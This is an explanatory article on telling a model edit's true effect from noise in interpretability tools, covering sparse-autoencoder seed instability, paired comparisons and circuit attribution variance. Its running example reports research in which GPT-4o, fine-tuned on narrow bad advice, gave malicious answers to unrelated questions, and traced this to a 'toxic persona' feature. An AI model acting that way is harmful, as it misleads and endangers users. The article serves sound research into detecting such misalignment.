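# Telling the effect of a model edit from noise in interpretability tools

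## What a before-and-after comparison measures

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. One common method is the before-and-after comparison, also known as model diffing, in which researchers change a model's weights, run the same interpretability tool on the old and new versions, and report what differs. Any such change is a model edit, from rewriting one stored fact to fine-tuning (further training on a chosen dataset) or reinforcement learning (training on a reward). The tool's output for one model is called the readout, and it may be a list, a diagram or a single score. Two readouts can differ even when nobody has edited the model.

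In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad advice about health, car maintenance and other narrow subjects. The fine-tuned models gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, a behavior called emergent misalignment. To find what had changed, the researchers ran the model on 44 prompts before and after fine-tuning and broke its internal activity at the middle layer into 2.1 million features. They averaged each feature over all the tokens (word pieces) in the conversations, subtracted the "before" average from the "after" average, and ranked the features by how much they had risen. The tenth-ranked feature, which they named "toxic persona", responds to quotes from morally questionable characters.

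If anything random enters the procedure, some of the 2.1 million averages will rise by chance, and some feature will top the ranking whatever the fine-tuning did. The OpenAI team took the top 1,000 features, pushed the model's activity along each one's direction, and kept the ten that most strongly controlled the bad behaviour. A later study of the same phenomenon, *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), found that 7–27% of features moved at all after fine-tuning, across both harmful and harmless data, and that a small fraction of features accounted for most of the movement. A feature can therefore move without having anything to do with misalignment.

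### Tools and readouts

A model's activations are the numbers it computes at each layer for each token. *BLOCK-EM* (2026), another paper on emergent misalignment, writes the activations at layer L and token t for input x as h_L,t(x), a vector of d numbers. People can seldom tell what a single number in that vector represents, so researchers train a second network to re-describe the whole vector.

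That second network is a sparse autoencoder (SAE). Its encoder turns the d numbers into a much longer list of m numbers, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder then approximates the original vector by adding up a few directions from a dictionary, one for each non-zero number. Each unit, with its direction and its activation, is a feature. In the OpenAI study, m was 2.1 million, and only 64 features could be active on any one token. SAE training starts from random weights, which depend on a seed (the number that fixes a program's random choices). *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) reports one case in which only 30% of features were common to different seeds.

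Other tools produce attribution scores, which measure how much an input, a component or a connection contributes to the model's output. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) describes the exact way to compute one for a component. The method runs the model on a prompt, then runs it again on the same prompt with the component's activation replaced by the value it would have had on a corrupted version of the prompt. The score is the change in output between the two runs.

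A circuit is the set of components and connections that a researcher judges, from such scores, to carry out a task. The usual procedure averages the scores over a sample of prompts and then applies a selection rule, such as a cut-off. Méloux and colleagues conclude from this that a circuit is a statistical estimate. It depends on the model, the prompts sampled and the settings of the procedure. A selection rule can also turn a small variation in the scores into a visible change in the circuit's structure.

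Researchers often compare two circuits, or two lists of features, using the Jaccard overlap, which is the number of items the two sets share divided by the number found in either. If two circuits each have 20 connections and share 15 of them, they have 25 distinct connections in total, so their overlap is 15/25, or 0.6. One minus the overlap serves as a distance.

### Four parts of one difference

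A readout can be written as

Y = T(M, r, X)

where T is the tool with all its settings, M the model, r the tool's random choices and X the probe inputs, meaning the prompts on which the tool runs. For an SAE, r includes the starting weights and the order of the training data. Running the tool again on the same model with a new r gives a somewhat different Y, and that variation is tool noise.

Whether X counts as noise depends on the claim. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, a Meta study of benchmark scores, splits the total variance of a score into variance from the model answering the same question differently and variance from the choice of questions. No number of repeated runs on the same questions can measure the second part. The same applies to probe inputs. X can stay fixed if the claim is only about those 44 prompts, but for a claim about the model's behaviour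 in general, the prompts are a sample, and another 44 might have given a different list.

Now add the edit. A recipe (the data, the training objective, the number of steps and so on) together with a seed s turns the original model M₀ into an edited model M_s. Suppose for the moment that the readout is a single number. The observed difference then has four parts:

Y₁ − Y₀ = τ + u_s + (e₁ − e₀) + (b₁ − b₀)

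- τ is the average effect of the edit recipe, taken over all the seeds one might have used.
- u_s is the deviation of this particular edit run from that average. Another seed would have given another u.
- e₁ − e₀ is tool noise, one contribution from each side of the comparison.
- b₁ − b₀ is the systematic artefact: an error that the tool makes in the same way on every run.

The distinction between e and b comes from measurement science. The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM) defines systematic error as the component that stays constant, or varies predictably, across repeated measurements. The rest of the error is random. Averaging over many tool runs therefore shrinks the random error e but leaves the systematic error b unchanged.

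An artefact of the same size on both models cancels in the subtraction, but one that depends on the model distorts the comparison. For example, an SAE trained only on the original model may describe the edited model's activations less well, and that shortfall can look like a change in features. Whether an error counts as random noise (e) or a systematic artefact (b) also depends on what gets repeated. The quirks of one SAE are random noise if a researcher trains ten of them, but a systematic artefact if the whole field downloads the same published SAE and reruns everything else.

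When the readout is a set or a graph, researchers replace the difference in the equation with a distance, which cannot be negative. Noise in a score averages out because it raises the score as often as it lowers it, but noise in a set can only increase the distance between two readouts of the same model. A Jaccard distance of 0.3 between readouts from before and after the edit therefore means little until one knows the distance between two readouts of the unedited model.

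### The variance of a difference

Let tool noise have variance σ² on each model. If the two tool runs are independent, the variances add:

Var(Y₁ − Y₀) = σ² + σ² = 2σ²

The standard deviation of the difference is then √2, or about 1.4, times that of a single readout. People forget this factor. Wang cites the report on Meta's Llama 3 models, which gives 95% intervals of around 7 percentage points for single models. The gap between two models therefore has to exceed about 10 points (7 × 1.4) to be distinguishable from noise, and many of the reported gaps are smaller.

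The two runs need not be independent, however. They can use the same prompts, the same seed or the same SAE, and then part of the noise is common to both sides. With ρ for the correlation between the two noise terms,

Var(Y₁ − Y₀) = σ² + σ² − 2ρσ² = 2σ²(1 − ρ)

Statisticians call this a paired comparison. At ρ = 0 nothing is gained. As ρ approaches 1, the noise cancels almost completely.

How much pairing helps varies a lot in practice. The best figures come from benchmark scores, where the same algebra applies. In a worked example in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), pairing reduces the variance from 1/6 to 1/9, which corresponds to ρ = 1/3 if both sides are equally noisy. *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations* (2026) compared image classifiers' results on original and altered images. The ratio of paired to unpaired variance was about a third for digital corruptions,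 0.87 for a more varied set of images, and close to one for the most extreme alterations. Pairing helps while the two sides still resemble each other, so a light edit should keep more of the benefit than heavy retraining. That is an inference from image classifiers, and neither study tested it on interpretability tools.

ρ has to be measured even when both sides use the same seed, because a shared seed doesn't guarantee that ρ is close to 1. Wang calls seed-fixing brittle because it works only on the exact same model, and in a before-and-after comparison the models differ by design. Once the edited model produces a different token, the remaining random draws apply to a different text.

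Suppose a researcher tracks the average activation of one feature, and repeated runs of the tool on the same model vary with a standard deviation of σ = 0.05. The readout is 0.40 before the edit and 0.52 after it, a difference of 0.12. If the noise is roughly normal, a difference must exceed 1.96 times the standard deviation of the difference to be significant at the usual 5% level.

| Design (invented numbers) | Standard deviation of the difference | Difference needed | Observed difference |
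|---|---|---|---|
| Independent tool runs, ρ = 0 | 0.071 | 0.139 | 0.12 |
| Shared random choices, ρ = 0.8 | 0.032 | 0.062 | 0.12 |

The 0.12 difference is inconclusive with independent runs but clear in the other design. A researcher who compared it with the error bar of a single readout (1.96 × 0.05, or 0.098) would have declared a change in both cases, wrongly in the case of independent runs.

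### This checkpoint, or this kind of edit

Suppose the researcher used the paired design, so 0.12 is well above the noise. The researcher has then established that this checkpoint (this one saved set of weights) gives a higher readout than the original model did. Someone deciding whether to release that checkpoint may not need to know more, and tool noise is the only random variation they have to rule out.

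Papers usually make broader claims, about a kind of edit rather than a single edited model. For example, "Fine-tuning on bad advice activates a toxic persona" predicts what would happen if someone else ran the recipe again. For a claim like this, u_s also counts as noise. A single edited model gives no information about the size of u_s, so the edit has to be repeated with new seeds to estimate it.

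Suppose the researcher does this, comparing each new model with a fresh paired readout of the original, and the five differences (also invented) are 0.12, 0.01, −0.04, 0.07 and 0.02. Their mean is 0.036 and their standard deviation is 0.061, which gives a 95% interval for the average effect from about −0.04 to 0.11. The checkpoint with the 0.12 difference did change, but its change was the largest of the five, and there is no good evidence that the recipe raises this feature. Tool noise accounts for roughly a quarter of the variance among the five differences (0.001 out of 0.0037). The rest comes from the edit runs themselves, so measuring more carefully with the tool will not remove it.

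A deterministic tool makes this mistake easier. With σ = 0, every difference between readouts is "real" in the sense that rerunning the tool reproduces it exactly. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (Chen, Le and colleagues, 2026) studies a graph of which SAE features fire together in the small model Qwen3-1.7B. On one type of graphics processor, rebuilding the graph gives a bit-for-bit identical result. Fine-tuning moved the graph by a Jaccard distance of about 0.06, but two runs of the same fine-tuning recipe with different seeds were already 0.034–0.038 apart. A single before-and-after pair would not have shown that spread.

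Language researchers met the same problem some years earlier. Most work on the language model BERT had examined one published checkpoint, so nobody could tell whether a finding applied to BERT's training procedure or only to that checkpoint. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) trained 25 new copies that differed in starting weights and data order. On most tasks the original fell within the range of the copies, but it beat all of them on one benchmark and did worse than they did on another, which may reflect chance as well as small differences in the training setup. To test an intervention, they recommend a paired design, which applies the intervention to several of the copies and compares each with its own untreated version. Unlike rerunning an edit from one starting model, this supports claims that extend to other starting models.

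The OpenAI study does fairly well by this measure. It ranked features by their average increase across nine misaligned models, each fine-tuned on a different set of obviously wrong answers, and the team reports that a single misaligned model was enough to surface the most relevant features consistently. These results are evidence about a kind of edit, which one before-and-after pair could not have provided.

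### Checking a readout that has no answer key

All of this deals with random variation. Finding b would be easy if we could compare a readout with the correct answer, but for most readouts of real language models we don't have one. For example, there is no list of the features GPT-4o uses. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) says that we cannot know whether the features SAEs find are genuine units of the model's computation or products of the decomposition method. Researchers can build small synthetic models in which they know the answer, as *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) does, or train language models to be interpretable by design, as *Sparse Transformer* proposes. Both approaches give researchers something to check a tool's results against, but a tool that does well on these models may not do well on an ordinary one.

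Software engineers call this the oracle problem, where an oracle is whatever tells a tester the correct output. Metamorphic testing avoids the problem by checking a relation between two outputs instead of the correctness of one. *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) introduced the idea, and one of its examples is a program that finds the shortest path through a network. On a large network, the answer is hard to verify. But if every link works in both directions, the shortest distance from A to B must equal the shortest distance from B to A. If the program gives different distances for the two directions, it has a bug, even though the tester still doesn't know the right distance. *Gimitest* (2026), which describes a tool for testing reinforcement-learning policies, gives the general form: whenever a relation r_i(x, y) holds between two inputs, a relation r_o(P(x), P(y)) must hold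 between the outputs of program P.

Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, applied this to SHAP and LIME, two popular methods that score how much each input variable matters to a prediction. One of their five relations is that changing the highest-scoring variable slightly should move the prediction more than changing the lowest-scoring variable by the same amount. The relation failed in 6% of cases on a house-price dataset and in 20–26% on a wine-quality dataset. They warn that a violation does not by itself show that the explanation method is wrong, since variables interact and models vary.

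Passing a test can also mean little. On the wine data, LIME ranked the same variable first for practically every input across all 27 models, so a relation about what should follow when explanations disagree was almost never tested. A tool that gives the same answer for every model is perfectly consistent but would miss every edit.

For before-and-after comparisons, the most useful relation uses models in place of inputs and requires that two identical models give the same readout, up to tool noise. A researcher can check this with an unedited comparison, which runs the full procedure with the unedited model on both sides and measures how large a "change" comes out. This check requires no opinion about which features are the true ones, but it can't detect an artefact that depends on the model. In the equation above, b₁ equals b₀ when both sides use the same model, so the artefact cancels out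 and returns as soon as there is a real edit. Detecting it requires a relation in which the model does change and the researcher knows beforehand whether and how the readout should change.

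## Sparse autoencoders trained with different seeds

Two SAEs trained with different seeds on the same activations from an unedited model will learn very different dictionaries. How much they differ depends on the size and type of SAE, and on the rule for deciding that two features are the same.

### Matching two dictionaries

The features of an SAE have no natural order, and shuffling them would leave its output unchanged. Feature 12 in one dictionary therefore need not correspond to feature 12 in another, so a researcher has to match the features of the two dictionaries before counting how many they share.

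The usual measure is cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The cosine similarity of two feature directions is 1 when they coincide and 0 when they are at right angles. Researchers commonly treat two features as the same if their cosine is at least 0.7, which means an angle of at most about 46 degrees. Two random directions are very unlikely to be that close, because in 768 dimensions (the size of the activations in the small models that most of this research uses) their cosine has a standard deviation of about 0.04.

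There are two common ways to pair features. Nearest-neighbour matching pairs each feature in dictionary A with the most similar one in B, so several features in A can share a partner. One-to-one matching gives every feature its own partner and chooses the pairs that maximize total similarity. The Hungarian algorithm finds these pairs efficiently. As an invented example, if A₁ has cosines of 0.9 with B₁ and 0.3 with B₂, and A₂ has cosines of 0.8 with B₁ and 0.4 with B₂, nearest-neighbour matching pairs both A features with B₁, and both pass the threshold. One-to-one matching pairs A₁ with B₁ and A₂ with B₂, so only A₁ passes.

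The choice of matching rule hardly matters on real SAEs. Paulo and Belrose found essentially the same share of common features with either rule. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found a Jaccard overlap of 0.978 between the sets of features that the two rules matched.

Another choice is which vectors to compare. Each feature has a decoder direction, which is its direction in the dictionary, and an encoder direction, which determines when it fires. Gerasimov and colleagues compare only decoder directions. Paulo and Belrose match features once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction, and count a feature as shared only if both matchings give it the same partner and both cosine similarities exceed 0.7.

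Some researchers average the similarities instead of counting matches. In *Position*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) average the absolute cosine similarity over all one-to-one pairs and call the result PW-MCC (pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient). A PW-MCC of 0.8 doesn't mean that two dictionaries share 80% of their features, because poor matches also contribute to the average.

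### How many features two seeds share

Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs with 32,768 features on the output of one feedforward layer in Pythia 160M, a small open language model. These were TopK SAEs, which keep the k largest activations for each token and set the rest to zero. They trained every SAE on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, so only the starting weights differed. Two of the SAEs shared 42% of their features. The 30% figure comes from a pair with 131,000 features each, trained on a feedforward layer of Llama 3 8B.

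Some of the features without a partner are interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A language model given only this description predicted with 86.5% accuracy which passages would activate the feature. The feature assigned to it in the other dictionary had a cosine similarity of 0.10 with it and fired on characters inside longer words, often in foreign-language text.

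Adding seeds reduced the share of unmatched features only slowly. Paulo and Belrose trained seven more SAEs on Pythia, for a total of nine, and about 35% of the features in a given SAE still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. A power law with an added constant fitted this decline significantly better than one without, which suggests that some features would have no counterpart however many SAEs were trained. Overlap fell with larger dictionaries and larger k, and rose with longer training.

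Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences between seeds to the training objective, which has many local optima. Song and colleagues ran experiments on synthetic data, where they knew the true features. When they gave an SAE 160 slots for 80 true features, each trained dictionary matched the true features well (an average cosine of 0.95), but two dictionaries trained with different seeds matched each other less well (0.77). Several learned directions were about equally good versions of one true feature, and different seeds produced different ones. When the SAE had only 80 slots for 800 true features, the match to the true features fell to 0.75 and the match between dictionaries to 0.60. Song and colleagues think real language models resemble this second case, with far more concepts than the SAE has slots.

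Seed differences can make an edit that does nothing look like a large one. Suppose a researcher trains a new 131,000-feature SAE on the model before and after such an edit, and the two SAEs share 30% of their features. About 92,000 features will seem to have disappeared and about 92,000 new ones will seem to have appeared, giving a Jaccard overlap of 0.3/1.7, or 0.18. If a real edit changed 1% of the features, those 1,300 would be hard to distinguish from the rest. Many of the "new" features would also have convincing descriptions, so reading those descriptions would not expose the mistake.

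### Features that return in nearly every run

An overall share doesn't identify which features to trust. To identify them, Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, of which 64 could be active on a token. All of them took the residual stream (the running total that each layer adds to) at layer 7 as input and trained on the same billion tokens in the same order.

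The researchers chose one SAE as the anchor. For each feature i in it, they counted how many of the other N = 95 SAEs contained a feature with a decoder cosine of at least 0.7. Call that count X_i. If the seeds are independent, X_i follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in 95 tosses of a biased coin, and the natural estimate of the feature's reappearance probability is

p̂_i = X_i / N

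The standard error of this estimate is √(p(1−p)/N), which is at most about 0.05 for 95 comparisons. With one comparison, p̂ can only be 0 or 1, so one pair of SAEs isn't enough to distinguish a feature that always returns from one that happened to return once.

The average p̂ was about 0.75. Gerasimov and colleagues call a feature stable if p̂ is at least 0.95 (a match in 91 or more of the 95 SAEs) and unstable if it is at most 0.05 (a match in four or fewer). They report that 52% of features are stable and 10% unstable in one place, but 45% and 8% in another, for what looks like the same setting.

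To test whether the unstable features matter, the researchers set groups of features to zero and measured how well the SAE still reconstructed the activations. They also fed the resulting reconstruction back into GPT-2 and measured how much worse it predicted the next token. Because unstable features fire less often (on 0.18% of tokens, against 0.44% for stable ones), the researchers removed four unstable features for every stable one. Removing the unstable features still made little difference on either measure, while removing the stable ones did much more damage.

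Stable and unstable features also differ in content. Automatic descriptions of unstable features tend to mention spelling, such as words that start with "Tro". The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the descriptions of unstable features and 11% of those of stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% of the unstable descriptions and 32% of the stable ones. GPT-5 could distinguish the two groups using only the descriptions, with 88% accuracy on a test set of 100.

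One might conclude that unstable features are just noise, but the geometry suggests otherwise. Any two non-parallel directions in a plane are enough to describe every point on it, so two SAEs can cover the same plane with different pairs of directions. No single feature would match, yet both SAEs would have captured the same plane. Gerasimov and colleagues tested for this by collecting the unstable features of one SAE, a, and finding the r directions that account for most of their variation. They then measured how much of the unstable features of another SAE, s, lies within those directions:

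share captured = ‖P_a X_s‖² / ‖X_s‖²

Here the columns of X_s are the unstable decoder directions of s, and P_a projects them onto the r directions from a. The directions from one seed captured the unstable features of another seed nearly as well as that seed's own directions did. The unstable features still spanned many dimensions. Their effective dimension was about 450 to 500, or 59–65% of the 768 available, compared with 80–81% for stable features.

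A synthetic test showed that this mechanism can produce the observed pattern. The test used 100 true features in 32 dimensions, with 20 of them confined to a single plane. Those 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time, while the other 80 reappeared in nearly every run. The researchers note that this doesn't prove every unstable feature in a real model arises the same way.

As the training data increased from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the unstable share fell at first and then levelled off at about 8%. In SAEs trained on a GPT-2 with random weights, which has learned nothing, the stable group almost disappeared, although automatic descriptions could still score well. Reappearance across seeds therefore provides information that a good description doesn't.

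### Why 75% and 30% are not like for like

The two studies seem to disagree badly. An average p̂ of 0.75 means that the anchor shares about 75% of its features with a typical other SAE, because averaging over features and then over runs gives the same number as averaging in the opposite order. In that sense the two figures are the same kind of quantity, but almost everything else about them differs.

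| | Model and location | Features | Rule for a match | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B, feedforward layer | 131,000 | Encoder and decoder agree | 30% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia 160M, feedforward layer | 32,768 | Encoder and decoder agree | 42% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2, residual stream | 16,384 | Decoder only | about 75% |

The stricter matching rule must lower the first two figures somewhat, but neither study shows by how much. The 52% figure for stable features cannot replace the 75% figure, because a stable feature has to reappear in nearly all of 95 runs, not just one.

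Dictionary size also affects feature stability, but how much depends on the model. When Gerasimov and colleagues increased the dictionary from 16,384 to 65,536 features at layer 7, the share of stable features fell from 45% to 43% in GPT-2 and from 51% to 32% in Pythia 160M. The unstable share in Pythia rose from 6% to 47%. The number of active features (k) can have an even larger effect. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that about 64% of features were stable at k = 64, 56% at k = 128 and almost none at k = 256. Researchers planning an edit comparison therefore have to measure stability on their own SAEs instead of relying on a figure from someone else's.

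### Dictionaries that only look stable

A high stability score can also be an artifact of how the runs were initialized. Fel and colleagues proposed archetypal SAEs in 2025 as a cure for instability. These SAEs restrict each feature's direction to a weighted average, or something close to one, of representative data points chosen by k-means clustering. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, noticed that every run in the original experiments started from the same points. The dictionaries were therefore identical before training, which mostly explains why they were similar afterward.

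Brzozowski and Chung distinguish stability, where two runs agree at the end, from stabilization, where two runs start apart and move together. Only stabilization is evidence that the data determine the features. Throughout training, they measured the distance between two dictionaries as one minus the cosine similarity between each feature and its nearest neighbour, averaged over features. With random starting weights, ordinary TopK SAEs on Pythia 160M began far apart and reached a distance of about 0.17 after 50 million tokens. Archetypal SAEs with random starting weights went from 0.88 to only 0.35, so the restriction slowed convergence. In a separate experiment, ordinary TopK SAEs that started from the k-means points ended closer together than archetypal ones (0.112 against 0.170, using one-to-one matching). These results come from one layer of one language model and one set of images,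 without a search over settings. Archetypal SAEs may do better elsewhere, but that would not answer the objection to the original comparison.

SAEs that are not archetypal can also agree because they share a seed. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in Gemma Scope, the company's public collection, started from the same seed. An earlier study had matched features between neighbouring layers of Gemma 2 with good results, which Paulo and Belrose think probably depended on the shared seed. Sharing a seed can still reduce tool noise in an edit comparison, but the agreement it produces is not evidence that the features are real.

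Brzozowski and Chung found a second source of false agreement in the cosine itself. Activations in a language model don't scatter around zero; they have a sizeable average, μ. Suppose two directions consist of this common part plus individual parts a and b, which have equal length and are at right angles to each other and to μ. Then

cos(μ + a, μ + b) = ‖μ‖² / (‖μ‖² + ‖a‖²)

If μ is three quarters as long as a, the cosine is 0.36, even though the individual parts have nothing in common. If μ is about one and a half times as long, the cosine reaches 0.7 and any two such directions count as a match. Brzozowski and Chung measured an average cosine of 0.362 between the k-means starting points for Pythia 160M, which fell to 0.002 once they subtracted the mean. This measurement doesn't cover trained features, so it doesn't show how much other published figures are inflated. Subtracting the mean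 takes almost no computation and removes the doubt about whether a shared mean inflated the cosine.

### Are TopK or L1 autoencoders more stable?

The main alternative to TopK is an older design that penalizes the sum of the activations (an L1 penalty), so the SAE learns to keep most of them at zero. Published results conflict on which design is more stable across seeds. Paulo and Belrose compared several types on GPT-2 and found more overlap between seeds with L1 training, even when they controlled for the number of active features. They suggest that TopK reduces the overlap because a feature switches on or off abruptly when it enters or leaves the top k. Song and colleagues found the opposite on Pythia 160M, where TopK reached a PW-MCC of about 0.80 and the L1 design scored lower.

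Song and colleagues also give a theoretical argument for TopK. If an SAE reconstructs its data perfectly with exactly k active features, and no two sets of k activations produce the same output, then any two such SAEs must learn the same dictionary, up to order and scale. The proof assumes the data include a particular set of k·C(m, k)² examples, where m is the number of features and C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k of them. For 16 features with 3 active, that is 3 × 560², or 940,800 examples. Their experiment with these settings used only 50,000, and TopK still came close to the true dictionary (0.97, against 0.63 for L1). So the theorem doesn't really explain the result even in this small case, and the required number is vastly larger for a dictionary of 16,384 features.

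Their measurements on Pythia are harder to dismiss, but two choices affect them. For each type of SAE, the researchers tried many settings and kept the one with the highest PW-MCC, so 0.80 is a best case. PW-MCC also averages over every feature, including those that almost never fire. The L1 SAEs had more of these, which lowered their average. Brzozowski and Chung, who don't take a side, report that Paulo and Belrose have suggested that different numbers of dead features (ones that never fire) may explain part of the conflict. Song and colleagues also attribute the 30% figure to standard L1 SAEs, but it came from TopK SAEs trained on Llama. This error makes the gap between the old result and their own look like an effect of architecture.

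Gerasimov and colleagues later compared the designs on GPT-2. An L1 SAE with about 62 active features had 81% stable and 0.3% unstable features, while a TopK SAE with 64 had 52% and 10%. But the L1 SAE explained less of the variance in the activations, 83% against 89%. When an L1 SAE with 91 active features and a TopK SAE with 32 both explained about 86%, 76% of the L1 features and 62% of the TopK features were stable. On this evidence L1 features are more reproducible, at least in GPT-2, but L1 needs more active features to reconstruct the activations equally well. Reconstruction quality matters in an edit comparison because a change in the part of the activations that the SAE fails to reconstruct won't appear in any feature.

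### Steady totals, changing features

Researchers often judge an SAE by overall measures, such as the number of active features per token or how much the model's predictions worsen when the SAE's output replaces the real activations. These measures can be nearly identical across seeds even when the features differ. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) reported an early example in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*. They trained "end-to-end" SAEs on GPT-2 to preserve the model's final predictions, without requiring them to reproduce the activations. They used two seeds, which changed both the starting weights and the data samples. The overall measures barely changed at any of the three layers they checked, but the features were quite different. In the same study, ordinary L1 SAEs learned similar features with both seeds, as did end-to-end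 SAEs that also had to match the activations in later layers.

If the number of active features per token rises after an edit by much more than it varies between seeds, tool noise is an unlikely explanation, even when the individual features can't be matched. But the total's stability across seeds doesn't support a claim that a particular feature has appeared or vanished.

### What an edit comparison can still claim

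The simplest remedy is to restrict claims to features that reappear when SAEs are trained on the unedited model with different seeds. The researcher trains several of these SAEs, estimates p̂ for each feature, and excludes the unstable ones. Five comparison SAEs are enough to remove the least stable features, since a feature with a true reappearance probability of 0.5 has only a 3% chance of matching in all five. A feature at 0.9 has a 59% chance, so five runs can't separate fairly stable features from very stable ones. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* describes a possible shortcut that uses six statistics from a single run to predict which features are stable. Its AUROC was 0.869, meaning that a randomly chosen stable feature ranked above a randomly chosen unstable one 87% of the time.

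Training one new SAE on the edited model is still not enough. In the GPT-2 experiment, about 8,500 features counted as stable, but each could be missing from up to 5% of runs, so as many as 430 might be absent from a single post-edit SAE by chance. Training three SAEs on the edited model and counting a feature as gone only if all three lack it reduces the expected number of false disappearances to about one (8,500 × 0.05³).

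This filter only works for features that the edit removes or changes, because a feature that the edit creates can't have reappeared on the unedited model. To find created features, the researcher has to look for ones that occur in nearly every SAE of the edited model and in none of the original. Rare features are a problem in both cases. In the TopK SAEs of Song and colleagues, matched features that fired less than about 2.4 times per million tokens had an average cosine similarity of 0.51, compared with 0.96 for the most frequent group. If an edit makes a model respond to one unusual phrase, a real feature for that phrase could easily fail a stability test on ordinary text.

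Features from different seeds may have similar decoder directions but affect the model's output differently. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) recommends reporting how many matched pairs have a high decoder cosine and how many also pass a test of their effect on the model's output. The output test is more relevant to a claim that an edit changed the model's behaviour by strengthening a feature.

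Where individual features are unstable, a researcher can compare the subspaces they span. The formula for the share captured also works with one SAE trained on the model before the edit and one trained on it after. The researcher has to compare the result with the same figure for pairs of SAEs trained on the unedited model. A result well below that level would show that the edit affected this region of the model's activations, but not which concept changed. No study described here has tried this on an actual edit.

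The third option is to pool several dictionaries into one. Gerasimov and colleagues merged the features of many SAEs, removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 that reappeared most often and trained the result briefly on about 2 million tokens. The pooled SAE reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary one, and stable features dominated it even when it was built from a modest number of SAEs. On a standard set of SAE benchmarks, it did slightly better on two measures and slightly worse on two others. The final training made some features less likely to reappear, perhaps because less stable directions help with reconstruction. Pooling requires training several SAEs to get one, but a researcher who builds the pool on the original model can apply it to every edited version.

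## Attribution scores and circuits that shift with the sampled inputs

Unlike SAEs, most attribution methods involve no training, and many give identical scores when run on the same prompts. Their results vary mainly with the inputs that researchers sample.

### Sampling error in a single score

The simplest case is a score that averages n random samples. If the sampled values have standard deviation s, the standard error of their average is

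s / √n

so halving the error takes four times as many samples.

KernelSHAP, a fast way to estimate SHAP scores, has an error of this kind. An input variable's SHAP score is its Shapley value, the average change in the prediction from adding that variable to those already included, taken over every possible order of adding the variables. Calculating this exactly requires the model's output for every subset of variables, and 30 variables have over a billion subsets. KernelSHAP instead draws n subsets at random, computes the output for each one with the missing variables filled in from the data, and fits a linear regression whose coefficients estimate the Shapley values. LIME also fits its explanation to a random sample.

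*Improving KernelSHAP* (Covert and Lee, 2020) proves that the variance of a modified version of KernelSHAP falls as 1/n, where n is the number of samples, so the standard error falls as 1/√n. The same rate is a hypothesis for the original version, though the paper's experiments support it. Covert and Lee ran both versions 250 times on one prediction from a census dataset, and nearly all of the error was variance, which more samples would have reduced. Drawing each subset together with its complement (the variables it leaves out) reduced the variance further.

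### From patching to a circuit

For circuits, the samples are prompts. A standard test task is indirect object identification (IOI). For example, a prompt says that Mary and John went to a store and that John gave a bottle of milk to someone, and the model should complete the sentence with "Mary". In the corrupted version, a third name replaces the second "John", which leaves Mary and John about equally likely. Researchers measure performance, M, as the score the model gives "Mary" minus the score it gives "John".

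An edge is a connection from one model component, u, to a later one, v. The activation that u sends is z_u on the clean prompt and z′_u on the corrupted prompt. Activation patching, the exact method described earlier, replaces z_u with z′_u one edge at a time, which takes far too long. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, and Méloux and colleagues count two model runs per edge for each prompt, or about 65 million runs for 1,000 prompts.

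Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates every edge's effect from two forward passes and one backward pass per prompt. It multiplies the difference in activation by the gradient, the rate at which M changes with the input to v:

EAP score = (z_u − z′_u) · ∇_v M

This assumes that M changes along a straight line. If M is flat near the clean prompt but steep further along, EAP gives a score near zero to an edge that matters. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, therefore introduced EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), which blends the corrupted and clean prompts in m steps and averages the gradient over them:

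EAP-IG score = (z_u − z′_u) · (1/m) Σ_k ∇_v M_k

Here M_k is the performance on the k-th blend. Five steps were enough in their tests. On six tasks in GPT-2 small, the resulting circuits preserved the model's behaviour at least as well as EAP circuits did. Some papers, such as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), score whole components instead of edges, but the formulas are otherwise nearly the same.

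EAP-IG gives every step equal weight, although the activation may move a long way in one step and hardly at all in the next. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, propose conductance-based EAP (CEAP), which multiplies each gradient by the movement in that step:

CEAP score = Σ_k (z_u^(k+1) − z_u^(k)) · ∇_v M_k

An example from the paper's proof shows how EAP-IG can rank edges wrongly. Over three equal steps of the input, edge A's activation moves by 1/3, 1 and 1/3, while the gradient is 1, 0 and 1. Its true effect is 1/3 + 0 + 1/3 = 2/3, but EAP-IG multiplies the total movement (5/3) by the average gradient (2/3) and gets 10/9. Edge B has a true effect of 1 and an EAP-IG score of 1, so EAP-IG ranks A above B even though B matters more. CEAP computes both effects correctly. (The paper prints the EAP-IG scores as 10/3 and 3 because it omits a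 division by three from both, but the order is the same.) The proof covers functions that are sums of separate branches, and a real network mixes its branches in more complicated ways.

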